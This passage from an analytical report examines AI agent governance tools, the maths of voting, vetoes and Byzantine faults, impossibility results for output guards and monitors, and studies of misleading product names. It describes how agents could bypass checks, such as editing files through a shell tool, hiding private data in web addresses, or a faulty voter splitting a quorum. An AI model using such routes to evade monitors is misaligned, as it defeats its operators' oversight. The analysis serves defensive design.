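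The announcement offers "majority voting" to protect an agent's memory from false information, and "approval workflows with quorum logic" to stop an agent from exploiting people's trust. Siddique doesn't say who votes, how many voters there are, or how many must agree, so neither phrase is specific enough to rely on. In April, the project's README, the introductory file that developers see first, listed different protections for the same two risks: integrity checks for memory and audit records for human trust. The ring rules also don't specify how Ring 1's "consensus" is reached, and treat it as a true-or-false value that arrives from elsewhere.

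### The announcement beside the README

An operating system's kernel is separate from the programs it controls, and the processor keeps those programs out of the kernel's memory. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, by contrast, provides "application-level (Python middleware) governance", according to the limitations section of its April README. Its policy engine runs in the same process as the agents, so they share memory. The rings are "logical privilege tiers" that the processor does not enforce. The included security rules are samples for users to adapt, and Microsoft warns that no built-in set is exhaustive. For isolation by the operating system, it recommends running each agent in a separate container, a walled-off environment on the same machine.

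The word "kernel" is partly justified, because the engine sits between agents and their tools much as a kernel sits between programs and hardware. But a kernel's security depends on its separation from the programs it controls, and Microsoft disclaims that separation in the README.

The claim about training concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out actions and receives numerical rewards. Microsoft's *ADR-0024*, a record of the design decision, explains that for each policy violation, the software subtracts a penalty from the reward. The model can learn from these penalties only if violations occur. Microsoft's page for the training package shows a setting for this, with the comment "Continue but penalize", and prints a count of violations.

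That page also reports a measured fall in violations from 12.3% to 0.0%, but 0.0% could be a rate of almost one in 2,000 before rounding. The word "ensures" presents this measurement as a guarantee. *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents*, a report on the launch in the trade publication Help Net Security, changed the wording to "targeting zero policy violations", which is closer to what a penalty can do.

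On a more charitable reading, a "violation" is a forbidden action that runs, so an engine that blocks every forbidden action would bring the number to zero. That zero would still be little evidence of safety, because an action that no rule forbids doesn't count as a violation, however dangerous it is. The toolkit also checks each tool call separately, and Microsoft acknowledges in the list of known limitations that the toolkit doesn't detect a harmful series of calls when the rules allow each one.

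Later releases have narrowed some of these gaps. Besides the working rings, version 3.6.0 added a container that can run the governance software alongside an agent. The May specification for the policy engine recommends evaluating rules in a separate process for high-security uses. Version 4.0.0, released on June 1, included more than 15 security fixes, and version 4.1.0 followed on June 9. Rubinlake, a consultancy, covers version 4.1.0 in its review, *Agent Governance Toolkit*. It says that the packages are still in public preview and that it has no production deployments to cite. It recommends a limited trial and advises against treating the toolkit as a complete solution.

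### When a BLOCK verdict blocks something

AEGIS, the package with the simulated boardroom, goes further in its promises, advertising guardrails on its website with the words "Not advice. Enforcement." and describing the rules as "code, not suggestions". The rule engine has five built-in rules and five possible verdicts: PASS, FLAG, BLOCK, ESCALATE_TO_HUMAN and HALT. The website doesn't define the verdicts or explain how HALT differs from BLOCK.

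As with votes, a verdict is binding only if a refusal stops the action. Otherwise it is advisory, whatever it is called. A rule check is usually a function that takes a description of an action and returns a value such as BLOCK. The program that called it may then stop, or it may print the verdict and continue with the action. The rules are code in both cases, so "code, not suggestions" is true even when the verdicts are only advisory.

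The sample program on the AEGIS website prints the boardroom's decision and then ends, so the decision is only advisory. A developer can make the GitHub check binding, but it runs only when someone opens or updates a proposed change to the code. The website warns about an agent deploying to production at 3 a.m., but that deployment would not trigger the check. To control it, a developer has to make the deployment program call the rule engine and follow the result.

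Microsoft's toolkit leaves similar work to the developer in places. The Python sample in the April README gets a decision from the engine, then has a line that begins "if decision.allowed", under which the developer puts the tool call. If the developer leaves out that line, the engine still evaluates the request but stops nothing. Connecting the toolkit to an agent framework can prevent this mistake. According to Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit*, the documentation for one such connection, the framework checks the policy before each tool call and blocks denied calls before they run. The developer doesn't have to remember the test each time, and the verdict is binding for all calls that go through the framework. Formal work on security specifies what makes a check impossible to skip.

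The newest version of Microsoft's policy layer also has five verdicts: allow, warn, deny, escalate and transform (which replaces the content, for example to remove private data). Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* describes a verdict "that the host enforces" (the host is the developer's own program). This phrase would also fit the AEGIS rule engine, and it makes clearer than "Not advice. Enforcement." that developers still have to do part of the work.

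### Where the limitation appears

Microsoft's list of limitations is specific and easy to understand, and Rubinlake calls it "unusually candid". But it corrects the announcement only for people who read it. The announcement has only a general warning that no security layer is a "silver bullet". In the README, the limitations come after the features, a row of green ticks for ten categories of risk, and a table of speeds. A careful developer will probably reach them before relying on the toolkit, and a mistake by that reader would do the most direct harm.

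Other readers learn about the toolkit from articles. Help Net Security's report describes the rings, the kill switch and the "kernel-style privilege separation" but mentions none of the limitations. Cloud Wars, a site for business readers, says the toolkit's core functions "make agents incapable of misbehaving". Agentic AI's technical summary, *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, claims that 0.00% of policy violations get through, and explains only much later, near the end, that enforcement happens outside the operating system's kernel. A manager who approves the toolkit after reading such articles may never have seen the limitations in the README. These are only a few articles, however, and they don't show what developers believe.

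Careful users can therefore find the limitation in the README, but the README does not really correct the headline. "Kernel" is particularly hard to correct this way because the limitation contradicts the word's ordinary technical meaning. A correction works better next to the claim, and Microsoft has shown that this is practical. In an April post for developers, Microsoft marks the toolkit's coverage of three of ten risks as "Partial". It also states in the main text that the toolkit does not yet check series of calls, and links to the full list of limitations.

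*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software that runs an agent on a user's own computer. The model proposes actions, and the surrounding program decides whether to authorise them. The title also uses a governance label, "policy-governed", but the abstract states that the software "does not provide formal safety guarantees". Jin, Jiao and Tong claim only that it makes agents easier to govern and inspect, and they add that users still need secure tools and careful policies. The disclaimer prevents readers from mistaking "governed" for a proof of safety, though it is not evidence that the software works well.

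A name can also include a warning. Claude Code's `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option lets the agent act without first asking the user for approval. Developers who type it can see what the option does and that it is risky, but not what could go wrong, and they may stop noticing a word they type every day. People who never type it, such as ruflo users who lose the approval step through that tool's default setting, don't see the warning.

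## What votes, vetoes and output checks can guarantee in theory

Some limits on safeguards are mathematical, so better code cannot remove them. Researchers have proved results about majority votes, groups with faulty members, and checks on a program's output or actions. Each result rests on assumptions, and a developer applying it to AI agents has to check whether the agents satisfy them.

### Majority votes and independent errors

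The usual argument for asking several models comes from the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each member of a jury has the same probability *p* of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, *p* is more than half, and the members make their mistakes independently. The majority of an odd-numbered jury is then right more often than a single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. With *n* members, the probability of a correct majority is the sum of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of *n*.

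AEGIS's boardroom has 17 agents. If 17 independent voters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 96% of the time, but this falls to about 20% if each voter is right only 40% of the time.

Now suppose that on half of all questions the 17 agents share a single judgment, perhaps because they are the same model, and that this judgment is also right 70% of the time. On those questions, 17 votes carry no more information than one. The majority's overall accuracy is then the average of 96% and 70%, or about 83%. Even an unlimited number of agents would raise it only to 85%, the average of 100% and 70%.

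*Odds Law* (2026) proves this ceiling in general. As a group grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability that a shared cause pushes members' accuracy below one half. In the example, this happens on 15% of questions (50% × 30%). If shared causes never push accuracy that low, the majority of a large enough group still gets almost every question right, though shared causes increase the number of voters needed.

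Researchers often express the loss as an effective number of voters, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between two members' errors. ρ is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the members always err together. In the example ρ is 0.5, so the 17 agents count as 1.9 voters. With a ρ of only 0.1, a thousand voters count as about ten. The effective number describes how much the share of votes fluctuates, not how accurate the majority is. The 17 agents' majority is still about as accurate as that of five independent voters, which would be right 84% of the time.

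### Measured correlation between language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions on each of two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. On the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when the researchers controlled for company. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

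When the only verdicts are "block" and "allow", two models that are both wrong about a case give the same answer, so a developer needs to know how often models are wrong about the same cases. Kohli measured this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent judges with the same individual weaknesses. The best single model was right 71.8% of the time, and on two other sets of questions the best model beat the panel.

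Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an equivalent panel of independent judges. Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree, so some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable minority views.

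Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their error correlation was 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, about one point above the average member. Hossain and colleagues also combined six leading models with five weaker ones. The mixed panel's errors were more independent, and its effective size was 3.8, but its accuracy was 91.5%, lower than that of the three strong models alone.

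AEGIS gives one model many roles, and there is only indirect evidence on how much this makes the roles' errors differ. Hossain and colleagues tested five models as judges, each with two prompt styles. On the main dataset, using the same prompt style had no measurable effect on how many errors two judges shared. Judges built on the same model shared fewer errors than judges built on different models in one dataset, and more in another. The prompts changed how a judge scored responses, which is a smaller change than giving it a role such as CFO or Skeptic.

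A vote can bring almost no benefit or a substantial one, depending on how often the voters make the same errors. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three trading signals from language models had an error correlation of 0.96, making them equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if their errors were independent. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three classifiers used the same model with different inputs to identify members of the public in recordings of council meetings. Between 24% and 30% of each classifier's errors were unique to it, and the majority vote scored 87.7%, higher than any of the three alone. None of these experiments tested AEGIS, LLM Council or ruflo, or asked models to judge tool calls, so a developer would have to measure the error correlation on the group's actual task.

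### What Byzantine fault tolerance secures

Condorcet's jurors are honest, but computer scientists have a separate theory for groups in which some members may malfunction or lie. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) began it. In the problem, a commander sends several lieutenants an order to attack or retreat, and they can communicate only by messenger. Some of the generals may be traitors and may tell different people different things, as a broken computer component can. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants follow the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they follow the order the commander gave.

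If one of three generals is a traitor, the loyal ones cannot reliably agree on the commander's order. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack", and Lieutenant 2 reports having been told to retreat. Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders. Lamport and colleagues extend the argument to larger groups. A group needs at least 3*m* + 1 members to withstand *m* traitors, so fewer than a third can be faulty. A group of nine agents can therefore withstand at most two traitors, and adding a tenth raises the limit to three.

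With four generals and one traitor, the solution takes two rounds. The commander sends the order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what it received, and each follows the majority of the three versions it has. If a lieutenant is the traitor, the two loyal ones still have two true versions each. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants have the same three versions, so they reach the same result. More traitors require more rounds of relaying.

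The proof assumes that messages arrive unaltered and that recipients know who sent them and notice when one is missing. If the generals can sign messages in a way nobody can forge, the problem can be solved with any number of traitors. Software gets this benefit only if it checks the signatures, which the version of ruflo that roman-rr reviewed did not do.

A two-thirds vote has no step in which members compare what they were told. Suppose four agents vote on a deployment and three approvals are needed. A and B approve, C rejects, and D is faulty. D tells A that it approves and tells C that it rejects. A counts three approvals and proceeds, while C counts two and stops. A and C act on different results even though the threshold is above two-thirds and only one member in four is faulty. skills.sh's *hive mind advanced*, a page on claude-flow's voting options, is therefore wrong to promise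 "robust consensus even with faulty agents" from a two-thirds majority. Having one program collect all the votes avoids the mismatch, but the result then depends on that program.

Even the full protocol guarantees agreement but not truth. Lamport and colleagues also wanted to stop a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they did not try to define what makes a plan bad. In their discussion of real computers, they note that a faulty sensor may supply a meaningless reading. The protocol then ensures only that every processor uses the same reading.

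In this theory, a member is sound if it follows the procedure. An agent that misjudges a dangerous deployment as safe and votes for it is still sound, so if all nine agents do this, the protocol will approve the deployment unanimously. A developer could instead count a misjudgment as a fault, but then a flaw in a model the agents share may make all of them faulty at once, far more than the third that the theory permits.

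A tolerated minority of faulty nodes can also change which option wins. In *Exact Fault-Tolerant Consensus with Voting Validity*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) give an example with ten nodes, three of them faulty. The seven sound nodes cast three votes for option 0, two for option 1, and one each for options 2 and 3. If the faulty nodes all vote for option 1, it wins by five votes to three, although option 0 had the most votes among the sound nodes. Xu and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a win for the sound nodes' favourite unless its lead is larger than the number of faulty nodes the system is supposed to tolerate. They also point out that computer scientists use voting to make machines agree, usually without caring which option wins, whereas an election is meant to reflect the voters' preferences. Describing a tool's Byzantine vote as democratic confuses these two purposes.

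The guarantees also depend on programs following a fixed procedure, which language models often fail to do. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents try to agree on a number between 0 and 50, with no reason to prefer any of them. A run ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop. Of 600 runs without faulty agents, only 41.6% ended with every agent agreeing on one of the numbers originally proposed. Most of the rest ran out of time. The larger of the two models succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%. For the larger model, merely mentioning possible malicious agents in the prompt cut the success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

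Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with 15 honest agents. In theory, a suitable procedure would let them withstand up to seven malicious agents. With only two malicious agents, the honest ones agreed in between zero and eight of ten trials, depending on the settings. Anand and Pappas then added a few lines of ordinary code that discarded the two highest and two lowest proposals before each agent made its next one, and all ten trials succeeded. The malicious agents in this experiment pushed towards extreme numbers, which such a filter is well suited to remove. Less obvious proposals might get past it.

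Both experiments used small models, and stronger ones may well do better. But the theorem shows only that a suitable procedure exists. To get the guarantee, a developer has to program that procedure, because prompting agents to reach consensus does not implement it.

### The arithmetic of a veto

If two reviewers can each stop an action, a dangerous action gets through only when both miss it. If each misses 20% of dangerous actions, together they miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2) when their errors are independent, but still 20% when they miss the same ones. Two reviewers with the same miss rate *q* and an error correlation of ρ together miss *q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*). At the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found for three leading models, the pair would miss about 13%. That correlation comes from comparing responses, so the 13% figure is only an illustration.

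Vetoes also stop safe actions. If each reviewer wrongly stops 5% of them, two independent reviewers stop 9.75% (1 − 0.95²), and 17 stop 58%. When reviewers' mistakes are correlated, adding reviewers stops fewer safe actions but also brings less benefit. Reviewers who make identical mistakes stop only 5% of safe actions in total. The table compares several rules, assuming independent reviewers with these error rates.

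| Rule | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 5% |
| Two reviewers, either can stop | 4% | 9.75% |
| Two reviewers, both must object | 36% | 0.25% |
| Three reviewers, any can stop | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Three reviewers, two must object | 10.4% | 0.7% |

"Two-reviewer approval" could mean that one objection is enough to stop an action or that both reviewers must object. The second rule is a weaker check than one reviewer alone, so a buyer needs to know how many objections are required.

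The percentages can also mislead about daily use, because dangerous actions are usually rare. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous. Two independent reviewers with vetoes would stop nine or ten of these and about 974 safe ones. Only about one stop in a hundred would be justified, and examining every stop would be a heavy burden if a person had to do it.

### Conditions for a binding check

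These figures cover only the actions that reach the reviewers. If a tenth of an agent's dangerous tool calls take another route, the pair that misses 4% of the dangerous calls it reviews misses 13.6% of them overall (10% plus 4% of the remaining 90%). Computer security's classical answer is the reference monitor, a component that controls access to data. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, which reproduces the entry in the current US catalogue of security controls, requires this component to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The catalogue leaves this control out of its standard minimum sets, even the one for high-impact systems, so adopting it is optional.

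An agent can easily break the requirement that the check is always invoked. If the check covers only the file-editing tool, an agent that can also run commands can use one to edit the same files. The check is not tamper-proof if the agent can change the rules or the program that applies them. This matters for Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, whose policy engine runs in the same process as the agents it controls.

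A policy engine can meet the size condition, but a reviewing model can't. People can read and test a short program that compares tool calls with a list, but nobody can completely analyse a language model with billions of parameters. A developer can combine the two by having the model judge each call and a small program refuse every call the model rejects. A proof can then cover whether the program refuses those calls, but not how often the model fails to reject a call it should.

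### Why an exact output guard may be impossible

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 5, 2026) works out when a check on a model's output can block everything forbidden and nothing else. In the paper, a guard is a program that reads a prompt and an output, then blocks or passes the output. A policy is the set of forbidden outputs. A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Both conditions are needed because a guard could meet the first alone by blocking everything, or the second alone by passing everything.

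If a language model can produce every finite string of characters, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some program can take any text, always finish, and correctly report whether the text is forbidden.

A program that decides the policy can serve as the guard, which proves one direction. For the other, suppose someone has an exact guard and wants to know whether a certain text is forbidden. They can try every combination of prompt and random seed in order until the model produces that text. The search must end because the model can produce any text. They then run the guard on the prompt and the text, and its output is the correct answer. An exact guard would therefore decide the policy, so an undecidable policy cannot have one.

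Some natural-sounding policies are undecidable. Take the rule "output no program that would ever delete the customer database". For any program X, a programmer can write a second program that runs X in isolation and then deletes the database. The second program breaks the rule only if X finishes. A guard that always applied the rule correctly could therefore be used to determine whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to essentially every question about what arbitrary programs do. Amer and colleagues prove a similar result for a policy that forbids exactly the false statements of arithmetic.

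Every guard for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, a programmer could fix them with a lookup table and get a guard that makes none, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. A guard that lets nothing forbidden through must therefore block infinitely many permitted outputs.

The theorem also covers committees, because a group of reviewing models with a voting rule is itself a program that returns a verdict. The limit therefore applies to both majority votes and vetoes. Taking the majority of one model's repeated answers doesn't avoid it either. Amer and colleagues prove that for an undecidable policy, any guard that makes random choices is wrong at least half the time on some output. Condorcet's theorem applies only when voters are right more than half the time, so on that output the majority is no more accurate than a single answer.

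### Exceptions and error rates

A developer can build an exact guard for a list of banned phrases, because a simple program can search any text for them. An exact guard is also possible for programs that must finish within a number of steps known in advance, because the guard can run each program in isolation and check what it does.

The assumption that the model can output any string is a strong one. Every real model stops at some maximum length, so it has a finite number of possible outputs, and an exact guard could in principle be a table with a verdict for each. In practice the table would be far too large, since there are more than 10^141 strings of just 100 lower-case letters. A much shorter program might do the same job, but no general method can produce the right guard for every length limit. Amer and colleagues note that this does not prove that an exact guard for a particular system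 is unavailable or would take a lot of resources. The impossibility result also holds under the weaker assumption that the model can output the special programs on which the proof depends.

The theorem doesn't establish how often a guard fails in use, because it counts strings without regard to how likely they are. A guard could make infinitely many mistakes, all on texts that no model will produce in practice. For any policy and any fixed pattern of use, there is a guard that blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of outputs. It passes a finite list of permitted outputs, chosen to cover nearly all those that occur in use, and blocks everything else. But no single method can compile such lists for an undecidable policy.

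A low average error rate offers little protection against attackers, because they deliberately choose unusual cases. Amer and colleagues calculate a minimum expected loss per use by multiplying the probability that the user is an attacker, the attacker's chance of success and the smallest loss from a success. If one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time and causes at least $1 million of damage, the expected loss is at least $500 per use, however well the guard handles other users. The theorem refutes any claim that a general guardrail is perfect, but it is not evidence that a particular guardrail works badly. Amer and colleagues therefore want anyone who offers an assurance to say which parts they have proved and which they have measured.

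### Monitors that watch actions

In the same paper, a monitor watches a program while it runs and can stop each action just before it happens. The paper's theorem for monitors is that an exact one exists if and only if the set of forbidden action sequences is decidable. This condition is often easy to meet. If an agent must never call the "delete database" tool, the monitor compares the name of each requested tool with that name and stops the program when they match. It doesn't have to predict whether the program will ever make the call, which the guard must do but can't do in general.

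The result requires a complete list of harmful actions and a monitor that sees every action and can stop it. The two requirements on the monitor closely resemble the condition that a reference monitor is always invoked. Where they hold, a policy engine's claim of "enforcement" can be proved.

The difficulty arises again when the harm is in the content of an action. Writing a file is an ordinary action, but the file may contain a destructive program that another computer will run. To stop the agent in time, the monitor has to evaluate the text before it is sent, so it has the same limit as a guard. If the other computer has its own monitor, that monitor can stop the destructive action itself. But when an agent sends a message to a person, no software can intercept what the person does next.

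### The argument of *The Two Boundaries*

*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) gave similar practical advice seven months earlier. McCann, who works at the company Mashin, distinguishes what a system can do from what its rules cover. Actions the system can take that the rules don't cover are a risk. McCann calls rules about things the system cannot do "theater", because they prevent nothing and may create a false sense of coverage. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can examine an arbitrary program and decide whether its actions will comply with a policy.

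McCann's solution removes the program's ability to act. The program can only produce a structured request, which a single boundary either carries out or refuses. The boundary checks whether the request has the necessary permission, which is decidable, and does not need to predict what the program will do. In a companion paper, McCann reports 454 computer-checked theorems about this design, including a proof that every action a program can express passes through the boundary. According to McCann, developers must build the design in from the start and cannot add it later as a library. If so, a toolkit added to existing agents could not provide this guarantee.

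The two papers use "monitor" differently, which explains much of their apparent disagreement. McCann mostly uses the word for software that only observes, and calls it a "governance boundary" once it can block. That boundary is close to what Amer and colleagues call a monitor. McCann writes that no monitor can determine in general whether an arbitrary program's next action will violate a policy. The theorem of Amer and colleagues shows that this is too strong for a list of forbidden actions, because a monitor can wait for the request and compare it with the list.

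McCann also argues that small gaps add up. If a monitor covers 99% of the ways an agent can act, the chance that at least one of 100 actions falls outside its coverage is 63% (1 − 0.99^100). This calculation assumes that each action independently has a 1% chance of falling outside the coverage. A real agent might use only covered tools, or an attacker might steer it to an uncovered one on the first attempt. The 63% is also not the probability of an accident, because an action outside the coverage may be harmless.

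One of McCann's examples shows how much judgment a single boundary still requires. A filter checks an agent's outgoing emails for sensitive information, but the agent can also send out private data by hiding it in a web address and opening the page. A single boundary would inspect that request too. It would still have to detect the private data in the address, though, and an agent can encode data in countless ways. A rule against opening any web page after reading private records would be exact and easy to enforce, but it would also stop the agent from looking up a postcode.

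## Experiments and surveys on how names and labels change reliance

Formal results limit what a safeguard can guarantee, but predicting what a developer will assume on reading the word "veto" takes evidence about people. Most of the closest evidence concerns other products with suggestive names or seals, such as driver-assistance systems and investment software, and the participants were mainly drivers and consumers. Only one of the studies below, a set of 16 interviews, drew largely on people with technical jobs. None of the studies tested the words "board", "council" or "veto".

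### Five names over the telephone

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 drivers, conducted for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers. The survey covered five names for driver-assistance systems: Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPilot Assist, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, and Traffic Jam Assist, used by both Audi and Acura. The systems could all steer and control speed, but the driver had to watch the road throughout. Interviewers asked each person about two of the names, chosen at random, without mentioning brands or describing the systems.

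In IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of drivers asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other four names. Six per cent thought a nap would be fine with Autopilot, against 3% for the other systems. About 800 drivers answered for each name, which gives a sampling error of roughly 3.5 percentage points, so chance can't explain the 15-point gap on hands-off driving. Teoh found that Autopilot had the highest share for every behaviour in the survey, while the other four names differed less from one another.

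Drivers also ranked the systems wrongly. Tesla's manual described Autopilot's steering as a "hands-on feature". Of the five systems, only Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel, because it monitored their eyes with a camera instead, yet at most a third of drivers thought doing so was safe. In Lee and See's terms, the drivers' trust had poor resolution because it did not match the real differences between the systems.

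The survey measured opinions about a name alone, whereas a Tesla owner also has the manual and the car's warnings. Few respondents had driven a car with such a system. News about Tesla may have shaped their answers, even though the interviewers didn't mention the company. IIHS describes fatal crashes in which Autopilot was on and the car had not detected the driver's hands, but this doesn't show that the name caused the crashes. Teoh concludes that a name can't teach people how to use a system but, as a piece of information, should not mislead them. The name Autopilot later became the subject of legal action.

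### One car with two names

Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, tested 90 drivers on a real road. Everyone drove the same Cadillac with Super Cruise, its logos covered. Half were told that the system was called AutonoDrive, and half that it was called DriveAssist. They learned about it from a printed guide, a video or a researcher's demonstration, then answered a questionnaire, drove about 31 miles on a highway with a researcher in the passenger seat, and answered a second questionnaire.

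Both versions of the training contained the same safety facts but emphasized different things. The AutonoDrive guide showed a smiling driver with their hands behind their head, while the DriveAssist guide showed a driver with their hands near the wheel. The AutonoDrive video had an energetic narrator who read the system's limitations quickly and flatly. Because the experiment compared two styles of marketing, it can't isolate the effect of the name.

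Of the 90 drivers, 88 correctly answered that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over at all times, but the two groups differed on what the car could do. Before driving, the AutonoDrive group was more confident in the system than the DriveAssist group on all eight questions about avoiding a collision, for example with a deer walking towards the lane. In most of these situations, the system was unlikely to do enough. After the drive, 84% of the DriveAssist group knew that the system does not respond to vehicles at its sides, compared with 44% of the AutonoDrive group. A developer could similarly know that they have to review what an agent does and still overestimate what the safeguard catches. A survey that asked only about the duty to review would miss that overestimate.

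The cameras in the car recorded some differences in behaviour as well.

| Behaviour on the road | AutonoDrive | DriveAssist | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands away from the wheel, first segment | 81% of the time | 61% | Yes |
| Hands away from the wheel, all segments | 88% | 77% | Yes |
| Feet away from the pedals, all segments | 70% | 54% | Yes |
| More than 5 seconds to retake control | 23% of drivers | 6% | Not at the 4-second limit used in the test |

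Super Cruise allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel, so doing so was a sign of confidence, possibly excessive, rather than misuse. The most direct measure of danger was how drivers reacted when the system handed back control without notice near the end of the outward journey. Singer and Jenness compared how many drivers in each group reacted within four seconds and found no significant difference (p = 0.22). The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, which sponsored the study, lists reactions of more than five seconds as a finding in its web summary, *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), but leaves out the test. The 23% and 6% represent roughly nine and two drivers, respectively. The researcher in the passenger seat also prompted drivers who were slow to react, and some drivers may have been waiting for that prompt.

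After the drive, 42% of the AutonoDrive group said the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group. Singer and Jenness suggest that branding may influence people even when they recognise it as misleading, but the report doesn't show that the people who recognised the name as misleading were also the ones who overestimated the system.

### Whether experience corrects a first impression

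In this experiment, half an hour of driving made some of the drivers' beliefs less accurate. The share of DriveAssist drivers who wrongly believed that the car would slow down for a tight curve rose from 27% to 62%. The two groups differed on all eight collision questions before the drive and on only three afterwards, because the DriveAssist drivers had become more confident. The AutonoDrive drivers' answers to those questions did not change significantly.

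In an older simulator experiment, which Singer and Jenness summarise, Beggiato and Krems gave 51 people a correct, overstated or understated description of a cruise-control system that keeps its distance from the car ahead. Over three drives, all the groups' beliefs became more accurate, and the people given the overstated description ended up trusting the system least. Singer and Jenness attribute the difference from their own results to what the drivers encountered on the road. In their experiment, almost nothing happened that could prove a belief wrong. In another study by Beggiato and colleagues, 15 people drove the same route ten times and tended to forget the limitations they had learned about but never encountered.

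Dangerous tool calls are rare, so a developer can easily use a safeguard for weeks before it encounters one. In that time, the developer sees it allow hundreds of harmless calls and may conclude that it works. If the driving results carry over, ordinary use will not correct the impression left by a label that overstates the protection, and may strengthen it. An incident or a deliberate test with dangerous calls would correct it.

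### Different words for the same software

"Algorithm" and "artificial intelligence" can both be accurate names for the same program, so if people react differently to them, the difference has to come from the words' associations. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) proposes that such terms affect how people perceive and evaluate decision-making software. Researchers have used the terms loosely, telling participants in experiments on medical decisions about a "computer program", "a well-trained algorithm" or a computer "capable of artificial intelligence". If the wording matters, some experiments that appear to disagree about people's attitudes to AI may differ only in the terms they used.

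There is some evidence that names matter. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels for AI-generated images, cites research in which the term for a system changed people's ratings of its fairness and their trust in it. A tool's maker could similarly call the same mechanism a "council" or a "second-model check". But ratings of a described system are only indirect evidence of what a programmer does with a tool.

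### "Certified" and "formally verified"

A seal, unlike a name, indicates that somebody has carried out a check. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of check, roughly an audit and a proof, in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it to let an adviser invest.

One group read about FinBot, an AI adviser, with no information on its quality. A second group learned that TÜV, an organisation Germans know from car inspections, had certified FinBot. A third learned that FinBot had been formally verified, meaning that a mathematical proof covered every possible input. Such a proof could show, for instance, that FinBot never recommends a risky portfolio to a cautious client. The fourth group had a human adviser with a professional certificate.

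The descriptions were unusually open about the limits of each label. According to the certification page, certification "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly", and according to the verification page, a proof of correct results did not ensure proper standards and processes.

| Average result | No information | Certified | Formally verified | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
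| Sense of understanding the adviser (1–5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Mean investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |

The three AI groups did not differ significantly in trust, mistrust or perceived dependability. They also did not differ significantly in the sum invested, whether compared by mean (p = 0.54) or by rank (p = 0.42). The paper's subtitle is nevertheless a question about whether verification is "decisive for investment behavior", and its discussion emphasizes the €15,000 difference between the medians. Many people chose round sums such as €50,000 or €80,000, so a few people's answers can shift the median a long way.

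Tausch and colleagues suggest that seals might influence behaviour without people noticing. That explanation requires a difference in behaviour, which the result neither shows nor rules out. Based on the spread of the investments, a rough 95% range for the effect of verification on the mean investment runs from €3,000 less to €12,000 more than with no information. The data are therefore consistent with a moderate benefit or none.

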